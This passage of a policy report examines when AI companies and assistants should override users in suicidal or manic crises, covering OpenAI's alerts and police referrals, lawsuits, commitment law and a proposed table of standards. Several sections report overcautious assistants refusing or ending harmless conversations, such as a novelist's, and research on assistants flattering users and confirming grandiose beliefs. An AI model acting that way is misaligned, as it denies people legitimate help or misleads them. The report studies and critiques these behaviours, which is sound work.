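Common Sense Media concluded that the alerts depend more on an account's accumulated history than on how serious any one message is. A teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework all year and then mentions suicide for the first time might therefore be no better protected than a new user. The alerts also didn't give the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't know whether it had happened ten minutes or three days earlier.

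OpenAI disputed the method. Its spokesperson told NPR in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that the researchers hadn't waited the roughly three hours it takes for linked accounts to become active. Common Sense Media replied that it had linked some of the accounts for longer than that and still received nothing.

The reply understates the objection. The accounts that produced alerts had existed for weeks, so a delay in activation could explain much of the difference that the testers attributed to history. It can't explain why some accounts past three hours produced no alert, or why one alert took three days. But the report doesn't give the number of accounts past three hours, and two without an alert would be much weaker evidence than ten. However, OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help pages only after reviewing a draft of the report, so a father who linked the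 accounts at six o'clock could easily have believed that they protected his daughter at seven.

These tests measure missed alerts but not needless ones. A system that messaged parents whenever a teenager typed the word "suicide" would have passed easily, even though it would also have reported students writing essays on *Romeo and Juliet*. A fuller test would include such students.

The testers also compared ChatGPT with mental health apps made for teenagers, where similar disclosures led to a call to a parent within 15 minutes. Such apps have an easier job because far more of their users are in distress, but 15 minutes is still a useful standard for how fast a company can act once it decides to. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that some of the group's money comes from AI companies whose products it evaluates, though the group says it has complete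 editorial independence.

### Adults who endanger only themselves

In August 2025, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its reviewers could alert the police to an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The company was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement" because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported the same policy a week later.

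The policy for adults appears to be unchanged. In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), OpenAI promises to notify the police of an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. For users who may harm themselves, it lists only crisis resources, encouragement to seek help, and the trusted contact feature it was about to launch.

One exception is OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026), which lets it release a user's data in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury to "a person", who can be the user. If a sister reported the user in case A missing, the police could ask for the user's chats, and OpenAI would decide whether the emergency justified handing them over. OpenAI normally tells users before disclosing their data to a government, but it can delay this when a warning would be dangerous. The possibility of disclosure is another reason for ChatGPT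 not to promise secrecy, though it could truthfully say that OpenAI doesn't normally report suicidal adults to the police.

The size of ChatGPT's audience is a strong argument for this restraint. OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users. If its 2025 estimate still holds, 0.15 per cent of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.5 million people a week. Reporting one in a thousand of those people to the police would mean 1,500 visits a week, many to people who would not have attempted suicide. OpenAI also doesn't always know where a user is.

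The argument is much weaker when a user writes that they have already begun a suicide attempt. A counselor at the 988 Lifeline would have to send help, even without the user's consent. OpenAI's published policy makes no exception for such a user. ChatGPT can urge them to call an ambulance, but they may be unable to. Such cases must be a tiny fraction of the 1.5 million, so OpenAI could make an exception for them without reporting everyone else.

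### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's rule on harm to others came under pressure after a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the company's part in the events (O'Leary, 2026).

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged an account belonging to the future attacker. Reviewers considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to inform the police. They banned the account, but found no "credible and imminent planning" and told no one. After the shooting, when the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

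A threat can be "credible" without being "imminent", because a user may seriously intend an attack but have no date in mind. A policy that requires both can exclude such a threat, as can US commitment laws that require imminent danger.

OpenAI had loosened its criteria by the time of the letter, a change it began some months earlier with advice from experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before reviewers can treat a threat as imminent and credible. Under the new criteria, O'Leary wrote, the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. California's law for therapists is narrower because it requires an identifiable victim.

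One shooting doesn't show that the old criteria were wrong, because many users may have written similar things and never hurt anyone, and OpenAI hasn't said how many. A referral might not have prevented the attack either. In Tatiana Tarasoff's case, the psychologist's report to the campus police didn't prevent her killing.

The ban itself is easier to criticize. By closing the account, OpenAI lost sight of someone it thought dangerous enough to exclude, and the person went on using ChatGPT under another account. When the company loosened its criteria, it could have reviewed the accounts it had closed under the old ones, but O'Leary's letter doesn't mention doing so.

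A referral to protect other people isn't an override. But suicidal users sometimes also talk about harming others, and the looser criteria make it easier for those conversations to reach the police.

### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company didn't identify the countries or agencies involved, or say how many referrals led to arrests. The company also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the looser criteria have made.

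OpenAI made 200 referrals in three months, or about one for every five million of its billion weekly users. To judge whether that is too many or too few, outsiders would also need to know how many referrals turned out to be groundless, and how many attackers OpenAI had flagged but decided not to report.

OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, and linked to news reports of two cases. In one, a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer was accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

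His lawyer denies the charges and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators could mistake an answer to ChatGPT's question, or a line in a story it was helping to write, for a plan. *Vitek* gave a prisoner the right to see the evidence and reply to it, which is hard to do when the evidence is half of a conversation. A company that refers a user should hand over enough of the conversation to make the user's messages understandable, even though this reveals more of the user's private life.

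OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of banned accounts. OpenAI will decide for itself which findings are "meaningful" enough to share.

### The people who read the chats

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that for some years OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress or self-harm among users.

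Software now flags conversations for trained staff to review. OpenAI says these reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and patterns in the user's behavior over time, and can dismiss a flag as low risk. Mental health and behavioral experts advise on difficult cases of possible violence.

It is doubtful that the staff can keep up. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep pace with disturbing material among millions of messages. OpenAI has a one-hour target for Trusted Contact but has not published how often it meets it.

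Suppose 1 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had a trusted contact, and their conversations showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent as often as everyone else's. Reviewers would have roughly 15,000 conversations to read each week. At ten minutes each, that is full-time work for more than 60 people, before counting false alarms. If 10 per cent signed up, the work would take more than 600 people. Telling every user about the feature would therefore mean hiring a much larger team or accepting slower alerts.

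OpenAI says it reviews appeals against bans, but it describes no similar procedure for someone whose contact or parent has received a mistaken alert. An appeal couldn't undo the alert, but the company could send the recipient a correction and stop the same harmless habit, such as writing crime fiction, from triggering another one.

A user could also misunderstand who reads their chats. In its help article on Trusted Contact, OpenAI promises that a conversation won't go to human reviewers unless ChatGPT warns the user, but this promise covers only that feature. Staff can read chats that the software flags for violence. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that people also read users' prompts, including ones with sensitive personal details, to improve OpenAI's models. Someone who accepts that a stranger may read her worst thoughts to keep her alive may still object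 strongly to having them read to improve a product.

### Other companies

Under its best-known program, Meta has contacted emergency services about suicidal Facebook users since 2017, while OpenAI leaves suicidal adults to seek help themselves. The difference is partly defensible because Facebook posts usually have an audience, unlike most ChatGPT conversations.

Anthropic's constitution discourages Claude from taking drastic action on its own initiative, but this doesn't settle what Anthropic's staff might do after reading a flagged conversation. In late 2025 Anthropic allowed only adults to use Claude, and Character.AI, which runs a popular companion chatbot, barred users under 18 from open-ended chats. Excluding teenagers avoids the question of whether to alert their parents, but only if the company can tell which users are teenagers. In the Common Sense Media tests, ChatGPT never moved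 accounts registered to adults into the teenage version, even when the testers said they were 13.

Public tests of several companies' products have mostly looked at what the chatbots say, which doesn't show how well the companies alert relatives or the police. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and others, and rated them an unacceptable risk for teenagers who want emotional support, though it found they had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide.

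### Lawsuits and privacy

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself sued OpenAI. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reports that the family alleges in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT encouraged the suicide and that OpenAI deliberately weakened its safeguards beforehand. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) describes another suit, over the death of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old who had allegedly come to rely on ChatGPT emotionally. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Rolls Out ‘Trusted Contact’ Feature as Safety Measure* (2026) reports that families of victims of the Canadian shooting have also sued.

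OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of the Raine suit. The timing suggests the publicity mattered, though the company had said in August it was already planning these controls and considering something like Trusted Contact.

The Raine complaint is mainly about how ChatGPT behaved towards the boy. An alert to his parents might have helped, but it would not excuse a chatbot that encouraged him. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so ChatGPT might give a hotline number at first and a harmful answer many messages later. Better alerts don't fix that problem, and a company could be tempted to act as if they did.

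Lawsuits also push companies towards sending too many alerts, much as fines that applied only to missed alerts would. When somebody dies after a company fails to send an alert, the relatives know whom to sue and may have the chat logs, but few people would sue over a needless alert.

The main argument against alerting relatives or the police is privacy, which OpenAI gave as its reason for not reporting suicidal adults to the police. A company that reports its users too readily may also lose them. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* questions whether safety and privacy have to conflict, at least for teenagers. For adults, Trusted Contact sometimes avoids the conflict because the user has agreed in advance to who will be alerted and how little they will be told, but the conflict remains for everyone who never set it up.

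## Whether the legal standards should apply to AI assistants

When a user has agreed to nothing in advance, a company that fears for her has to decide on its own what it may do. Hospitals face the same problem, and legislatures and courts have spent decades writing rules for them. The argument for holding assistants to similar rules goes like this:

1. Defeating a competent adult's choice about their own life wrongs them, and a more intrusive act wrongs them more.
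2. States put safeguards on commitment because officials predict danger poorly, have far more power than the people they detain, and may have reasons of their own for acting.
3. Companies that run assistants also predict danger poorly, have far more power than their users, and have reasons of their own.
4. Companies therefore owe their users similar safeguards, in proportion to how intrusive the act is.

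The legal standards should apply to AI assistants in proportion to the severity of the intervention. An assistant doesn't need a tribunal's permission to warn a user about a bad investment, but it should need better grounds, stronger evidence and more review as it moves from warnings towards calling the police.

### Whether saving a life can wrong someone

Suppose the user in case A, who has a suicide plan and a date, is fully able to decide, and a company saves their life by phoning their sister. The company may have wronged them, odd as that sounds, because an act can be justified and still wrong somebody. In Feinberg's example, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to keep warm. He did the right thing, but he still owes the owner for the furniture. A company that breaks a user's confidence to keep them alive likewise owes them at least an explanation,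 and a serious answer if they complain.

A harder objection is that a user's request may not really be the user's own choice, because assistants influence what people want. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some conversations, the assistant emphatically confirmed users' grandiose ideas about themselves. Some users sent messages the assistant had written for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users also rated conversations with potential for such distortion more favorably than average, so their approval at the time is weak evidence that a choice was really theirs.

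This matters for case B, in which an apparently manic user orders the assistant to invest their life savings tonight. If the assistant has spent three weeks praising the venture, the order may reflect that praise more than the user's own judgment. But the company whose product encouraged the user is poorly placed to judge which of the user's wishes are authentic. Without overriding the user, the assistant could admit that it was too enthusiastic and explain the risks it omitted.

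A test of authenticity would also let a company set aside almost anything a user wanted, since outside influences shape everyone's wishes. Capacity is a narrower test. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), which evaluates how language models handle mental health crises, treats consent as inseparable from capacity. A user who understands the venture's risks and can weigh them is still making a choice, even if a chatbot influenced it, as a persuasive friend might.

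### A company is not the state

The due process rules in the US Constitution bind governments. A company can't lock anyone up, and a user who dislikes its rules can often go elsewhere. Refusing to help someone also restricts them far less than detention does, just as a bookshop that won't order a book doesn't take away the customer's liberty.

The comparison with hospitals has another weakness. A woman who hears her neighbor threaten to kill himself may call the police immediately, without a second opinion or clear and convincing evidence, because the law places those safeguards on the officials who might then detain him. A company could fairly ask why it should have to meet a stricter standard than she does before making the same call.

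An AI assistant should need somewhat more evidence than a neighbor does before calling the police about someone, though less than a court would require. The neighbor has probably met the person and may make only one such call in her life, whereas a company applies its policy to strangers. If the company has a billion weekly users and its threshold is slightly too low, the police will visit thousands of people unnecessarily.

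*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Florida woman who, in messages to Claude, threatened a gun attack on the sheriff's office. Anthropic noticed the messages and told the authorities, who arrested her in September 2026 for making written threats. She said she had been using Claude as a diary. This was not an override, because she had threatened other people, but it shows how much depends on the company's decision, since officers learned what she had written only because Anthropic chose to tell them.

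Legislatures authorize doctors and police officers to override people, and can withdraw that authority. Nobody has given an AI company similar authority, except sometimes the user. This difference between a company and the state is therefore a good reason for lighter safeguards on refusals, but not on external alerts.

### Whether small interventions need any safeguards

The formula for thresholds allows intervention on weak evidence when the act is nearly harmless, but only if the act also does some good. So the fact that a refusal or a referral does a user little harm is not enough to justify an assistant intervening at the slightest sign of danger.

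It is uncertain how much good chatbots do by suggesting outside support. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health concerns who had turned to chatbots for emotional support. Nearly everyone who had received a suggestion of professional or crisis support approved of it, but these suggestions had no detectable link with whether people contacted a professional or put off acting on suicidal urges. People who received a suggestion to turn to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to contact someone they trusted. These are only correlations, and chatbots may suggest friends mostly to people who already have friends they can turn to.

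The harm is easier to document. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) warns that users can feel rejected when a chatbot listens sympathetically and then abruptly switches to a script, and that this feeling may increase the physical danger that refusals are supposed to reduce.

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian et al., 2026) surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One man had remarked that a single drink tired him more than it used to, and the assistant replied that it couldn't give medical advice. Another had been angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later thought it had been right. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated refusals 3.6 on average and professionals 4.1. Both averages are close to neutral, and most of the rated examples came from complaints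 in the news or on Reddit, so ordinary refusals may do less harm.

Weak evidence can therefore justify a refusal, but the assistant should still ask a question first and give its reason. Both take a few seconds. A company should not skip them just because each refusal is trivial, because the number of refusals can be large. If a company with a billion users wrongly refused one in a hundred each week, it would make ten million wrongful refusals a week.

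Some of those users would also leave. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) expects people who can't get emotional support from mainstream assistants to move to role-play communities or to models they can download and run themselves. In those cases, refusing protects nobody, and the company can no longer help.

### What companies stand to gain

Some chatbots give people in crisis only a hotline number. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that developers design them this way to limit their legal liability. Such a chatbot will advise people who feel a little sad but stop advising them when they are in real danger. Kaveladze and colleagues want governments to shield developers from liability if they follow agreed guidelines for crisis support. Several of them work or have worked for Microsoft,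 which could benefit from such a shield, but the incentive they describe is still plausible.

Companies also profit from pleasing their users. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers train models on people's judgments of which answer they prefer, which rewards agreement and reassurance. So a company may have a motive to refuse the user in case A and to obey the user in case B, and neither motive has much to do with what is good for those users.

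In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) favors a legal duty on AI companies to protect or warn, because it would clarify their liability. But Fortune (2026) reports a concern that a duty to act on what users write could lead companies to monitor less, so that they can say they didn't know about a danger.

Doctors have mixed motives too, such as the fear of blame that an English psychiatrist described in a colleague. But a doctor who detains a patient has to justify the decision to a judge or tribunal that doesn't share that fear. AI companies face no equivalent review, which is the best reason to involve someone from outside in their most intrusive decisions.

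### Commitment law as a model

Commitment law may seem a strange model for AI assistants. The UN's disability committee wants states to abolish it, and Coleman doubts that it does lasting good. In Pittsburgh, detention nearly doubled deaths by suicide and overdose among patients who were borderline cases for commitment.

These are objections to the power to detain people. The argument for safeguards would apply the limits on that power to companies without giving them the power, so someone who thinks states detain too many people should want companies to face at least as many limits. The Pittsburgh finding also suggests that a company that sends external alerts should have to find out what happened to the people concerned, a requirement that commitment law mostly lacks.

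However, AI assistants shouldn't copy the legal requirement of a mental disorder. An assistant can't diagnose anyone, and a rule based on diagnosis would face the same charge of discrimination as the law. Xu and colleagues make a similar complaint about special rules for "vulnerable groups". They imagine a user who is seventy-eight, lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse, and ask which group's rules should apply. They would prefer that the assistant respond to the situation the conversation reveals, and drop its assessment when the situation passes. For example, an assistant shouldn't question a woman's purchases in July just because she was manic in March.

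They keep some role for groups, especially children, whose risks may never show in what they type. For adults, their approach fits the rule that capacity must be assessed for a particular decision at a particular time. It would still not satisfy the UN committee, which also rejects capacity tests. But without some test of this kind, a company would have to either obey confused users as it obeys everyone else or override people who understand what they are doing.

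Critics say short commitment hearings can look fair but change nothing, and a company's appeals page could have the same flaw. To detect this, outsiders would need to examine a sample of the company's decisions to override users, including ones that nobody appealed.

### Reporting facts and leaving the judgment to others

An assistant usually sees only text, so perhaps it should never judge whether users are in danger or able to make their own decisions. It could report facts, such as that a user has written a suicide plan with a date, and leave the judgment to a relative, doctor or officer who can see the person. Judges who require a recent overt act similarly prefer facts to predictions.

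But the company would have to judge danger when choosing which of a billion people's words to report, and to whom. If it reported every suicide note to avoid making that judgment, it would send the fictional note from the novel in case D to the novelist's mother. The proposal also doesn't cover refusals and delays, where there is nobody to report to.

It is more convincing as advice about what an alert should contain. A message that describes what the user wrote, and when, is more useful than a risk score and doesn't diagnose the user. The time matters because people can move towards a crisis and back to stability within a single conversation, as *AI and Suicide Prevention* explains. But such a message reveals more about the user than a bare request to check in. Cheon and colleagues would limit a report to what is needed to prevent the harm, which is a reasonable compromise.

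### When there is no time for a hearing

Someone who has begun a suicide attempt can't wait for a hearing, so the law allows an emergency hold first and a review afterwards. A company can likewise intervene first and review the decision afterwards, which can lead to a correction and a better rule. Cheon and colleagues recommend telling a user about a report to the police once the danger has passed, unless this would obstruct an investigation or create a new risk. They read 27 public documents from six large American AI companies and found no promise to tell users.

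Many cases are less urgent than they seem. If the user in case A writes on Monday about Friday, the company has four days to ask questions, suggest people to talk to and have someone read the conversation.

An AI assistant can also prepare before there is any danger. *Between Help and Harm* suggests that a chatbot ask users about their crisis plan, help them write one if they have none, and then guide them through the next hour or day. One clinician whom Tang and colleagues interviewed tells all her patients at the start that she will act if she becomes very worried that they will kill themselves. Because she gives this kind of notice early, an emergency can't prevent it, and her patients know the rule before they decide what to tell her.

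### What writers on AI and wellbeing propose

*Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) criticizes AI developers for treating safety and autonomy as a binary choice, which leaves the responses in between mostly undefined. Several writers have tried to define them.

Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one mode that aims at a user's long-term wellbeing. Users would opt in and pick a role for the assistant: a concierge that does as they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. A coach might tell a user that a business plan is weak, but it would have to give its reasons, and the user could overrule it. This design works well for ordinary advice because the assistant never does more than warn the user. It offers less protection in case B, since a manic user at midnight would probably pick the concierge.

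Laukkonen and colleagues ask when an assistant may resist a person's stated wish for the sake of their longer-term good, and who has the standing to say what that good is. They leave both questions open, though they want users to keep the power to choose the system's aims. Their worry about hidden values applies to any rule that lets a company decide a user would be better off without what she asked for.

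*Who Does Your AI Work For?* considers a user who asks an assistant with duties like a trustee's to recommend a vape. By the paper's criteria, such as how severe and how acute a harm is, a warning seems to be enough, though a trustee concerned only with health might refuse. If the assistant had to refuse this request, it would also have to refuse requests for recipes with too much butter.

Most of the proposals for crises involve asking more questions. Kaveladze and colleagues would model chatbots on "community helpers", such as teachers and religious leaders with some training in recognizing a crisis. The chatbot would ask directly about the danger, respond in proportion to it, and help the person work out a feasible next step, perhaps by rehearsing a call to a crisis line. It would still recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objected. A clinician in Tang's study said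 she raises her level of concern in steps, depending on whether a patient has a plan, has the means to carry it out, and has tried the same thing before.

Cheon and colleagues come closest to a legal standard, with eight criteria for reporting a user to the authorities. Among other things, the harm must threaten life or physical safety and should normally be imminent. A person must make the decision, using facts from the conversation and criteria the company has published. They recommend referring self-harm cases to crisis or emergency services, and never to the police, because people who fear coercion hide suicidal thoughts. That is right as a general rule, but hard to follow where calling the emergency services also brings the police.

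### How people react when assistants overstep

Public opinion shows what people expect, though it can't settle what a company may do to one user. *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) reports a field study in which 305 people considered assistants with different degrees of initiative in 23 everyday scenarios. They broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own, even though they did not always see such actions as reducing their autonomy. "Soft" seems to mean gentle here, rather than what Feinberg meant by it.

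This last result is the most useful. If people can fail to notice that an assistant has taken a decision away from them, a company can't treat a lack of complaints as a sign that users welcome its overrides, so it has to tell them what the assistant did.

In *From Whether to How Much* (2025), Mihale-Wilson asked 272 people how much of a task they would hand over to an assistant, again in 23 everyday scenarios. They most often chose to hand over part of it. Both results suggest that people would more readily accept an assistant that takes control by degrees than one that either obeys or takes over completely.

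How people react when an assistant books a table or orders groceries may not predict how they would react in a suicidal crisis. In the survey of people who turn to chatbots for support, 22 per cent ranked an immediate connection to a human as the best of six responses to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves, and 25 per cent ranked it last. No default will suit both groups, which is another reason to ask people in advance. Respondents agreed much more about honesty, with 88 per cent saying it was very or extremely important that an assistant be honest about its uncertainty and limits. Openness about the limits of privacy came second of the seven qualities, and warmth came last.

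### A standard for each act

The table below is original to this report, and no legislature, court or company has adopted it. It covers only acts meant to protect an adult user from harm to themselves. It also includes warnings and requests for confirmation, which aren't overrides, because an assistant should usually try them first.

| Act | Ground | Capacity | Evidence | Who decides | What the user learns | Review |
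|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Any real risk | Presume it | A plausible sign | The assistant | The risk | None, since the user can ignore it |
| Ask to confirm | A large or lasting loss | Presume it | A plausible sign | The assistant | Why it is asking | The user's answer |
| Refuse to help | Help would lead directly to serious harm, and nobody better placed will check first | Some doubt if the user could die, otherwise a specific reason for doubt | Facts in the conversation, normally after a question | The assistant, under published rules | That it is refusing, and why | The user's reply, then a person on request |
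| End the chat | Continuing makes the harm worse, as with a delusion, and there is no sign of suicidal danger | A specific reason for doubt | A pattern over many messages | The assistant, under published rules | Why, and where else to turn | The user can start a new chat at once |
| Block or delay an action | A large loss that is hard to undo | A specific reason to doubt this decision | Facts such as incoherent answers; a small chance of impairment is enough | The assistant for a few hours, then a person | Why, until when, and how to object | A person who can release the action by morning |
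| Alert a chosen contact | A danger that the user agreed to in advance | Needed at the time of agreeing | The agreed signs are clearly present | A trained person | The plan to send an alert, with time to answer | A correction if the alert was wrong |
| Alert someone else | Death is a serious prospect within days, and milder steps have failed | Strong evidence that the user lacks it | Clear and convincing evidence of the facts, and a substantial chance of death | Two trained people, one from outside the company | The alert, beforehand if safe and otherwise soon after | Outside review within days, and a correction |
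| Call the police | An attempt has begun or is about to, and no gentler help can arrive in time | Serious doubt, which an attempt normally raises | Reasonable grounds, based on explicit words | A trained person on duty | The call, beforehand if safe and otherwise soon after | Outside review of every call, and published totals |

An AI assistant would need less evidence to call the police than to alert a relative the user didn't choose, even though calling the police is more intrusive. The lower standard is justified because the grounds for calling the police are much narrower, and because someone who has begun a suicide attempt may die within the hour. States make the same exception when they require less proof for an emergency hold than for a long commitment.

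"Clear and convincing evidence" applies to present facts, such as the plan, the date and the user's refusal of other help, not to the prediction that the user will die. "Substantial" is as vague here as it is in a statute, so a company using this standard should publish the probability it means by the word.

For refusals, a suicide plan meets the condition that nobody better placed will check first, while a medical decision does not. Nobody will examine the user in case A before Friday unless somebody arranges it, but hospital staff will speak to the dialysis patient in case C before they stop treatment.

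### Verdicts on the four cases

In case A, the assistant should refuse to give any help with the plan but stay in the conversation. It should ask whether the user has the means to carry out the plan, how firm the intention is and what might change it. It should also suggest telling a particular person and offer to help write the first message. It can't promise secrecy. If the user chose a contact in advance, the company should tell the user and then alert that person.

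If the user chose nobody for the company to contact, the company should not phone the family on Monday, because it has clear evidence of a plan but no evidence about the user's capacity, and the chance of death is probably below 10 per cent. This could change by Thursday night if the user has rejected every other kind of help and no longer makes sense. If the user writes that an attempt has begun, the company should send help at once.

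Under this verdict, a lucid user who writes nothing more after Monday may die on Friday, when a call to the right relative might have prevented the death. But a company that knows nothing about the family can't tell which relative to call, and other users would trust it less if it made a practice of phoning families. In the survey of people who turn to chatbots for support, 21 per cent said they did so partly because they feared what would happen if they told a professional. Someone who gives less weight to that fear, or to the user's capacity, could reasonably want the company to call on Monday.

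Current practice is sometimes more restrained than the table and sometimes lacks the safeguards it sets out. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature comes close to the standard for chosen contacts, but OpenAI promises no correction after a mistaken alert. Its policy of not reporting suicidal adults to the police is more restrained than the table when an attempt has begun. Cheon and colleagues found that the other five companies' documents don't rule out sending self-harm cases to the police, and that none says a person decides on a referral. Those policies fall short of the table, though the companies may do better in practice, since according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* no company was known to report self-harm to the police in early 2026. China's rules also fall short, because they require a provider to contact someone even if no person has checked the conversation.

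In case B the assistant should ask about the amount, the recipient and any deadline. If the answers make sense, it should send the money, even if it thinks the venture is foolish. If they don't, it can hold the transfer until morning, when a person must review the case. If the user gave instructions about large transfers while well, the assistant should just follow them. OpenAI's rules on confirming important steps are consistent with asking first. But OpenAI's example of a user with signs of mania falls short, because the assistant avoids even a flight search without saying that it is refusing. The rules also don't provide a person to whom such a user can appeal by morning.

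The assistant should write the letter in case C. The patient is lucid, has a legal right to refuse treatment and will see hospital staff before anything happens. The assistant could offer to add questions about what stopping dialysis will be like, as long as it doesn't make the letter depend on the answer. Anthropic's constitution supports writing the letter. OpenAI has no rule about refusing treatment, so the result under its rules is less certain. An assistant that sent a crisis number instead would not meet the table's standards for ground, capacity or evidence.

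The assistant should write the suicide note for the novelist in case D. Nothing in the conversation suggests danger, so even a warning would be unjustified. The assistant could ask about the character if that helped with the writing. According to *AI and Suicide Prevention*, in February 2026 Google's Gemini redirected prompts with a high probability of self-harm to crisis resources and did not continue the conversation. If that filter caught the novelist, the response would fall well short of the standard in the table. American chatbot laws would offer the novelist little protection because, as Hanson notes, none sets a specific threshold for ending a conversation.

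### What changes if a premise is false

Many people will accept only part of the argument, so the next table shows, for each claim, how the standards and verdicts would change if just that claim were false.

| If this is false | Standards that change | Cases that change |
|---|---|---|
| Defeating a competent adult's choice wrongs them | The capacity column disappears | In case C, preventing the death could justify refusing the letter. In case A, danger alone could justify phoning the family |
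| Companies predict danger poorly | Evidence is easier to obtain, and fewer decisions need a second reader | In case A, the company could learn sooner that death was likely, but would still need evidence about capacity |
| Companies have far more power than users | Refusals and ended chats need no review | None, though the novelist would have no one to appeal to after a mistaken refusal |
| Companies have reasons of their own | Employees can do all the reviewing | None, though decisions about alerts might be faster |
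| Safeguards should be in proportion to the act | Every act needs the same safeguards, whether many or few | With many, the assistant couldn't hold the transfer in case B overnight. With few, the company could phone the family in case A on Monday |

The claim about power is the weakest of these when an assistant refuses a request, because many users can open another assistant in a minute. It is stronger for a user like the woman in Tang's study, who relies on chatbots to manage a disability and saves her energy for the people she can see. Rejecting the claim would make little difference to calls to the police, because the officers who arrive have the state's power regardless of how much power the company has.

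The claim about prediction is the most likely to become false, as detectors improve and assistants remember more about their users. Better prediction would make external alerts more accurate and might justify sending some of them earlier. It wouldn't affect case C, where everyone already knows the patient will die without dialysis.
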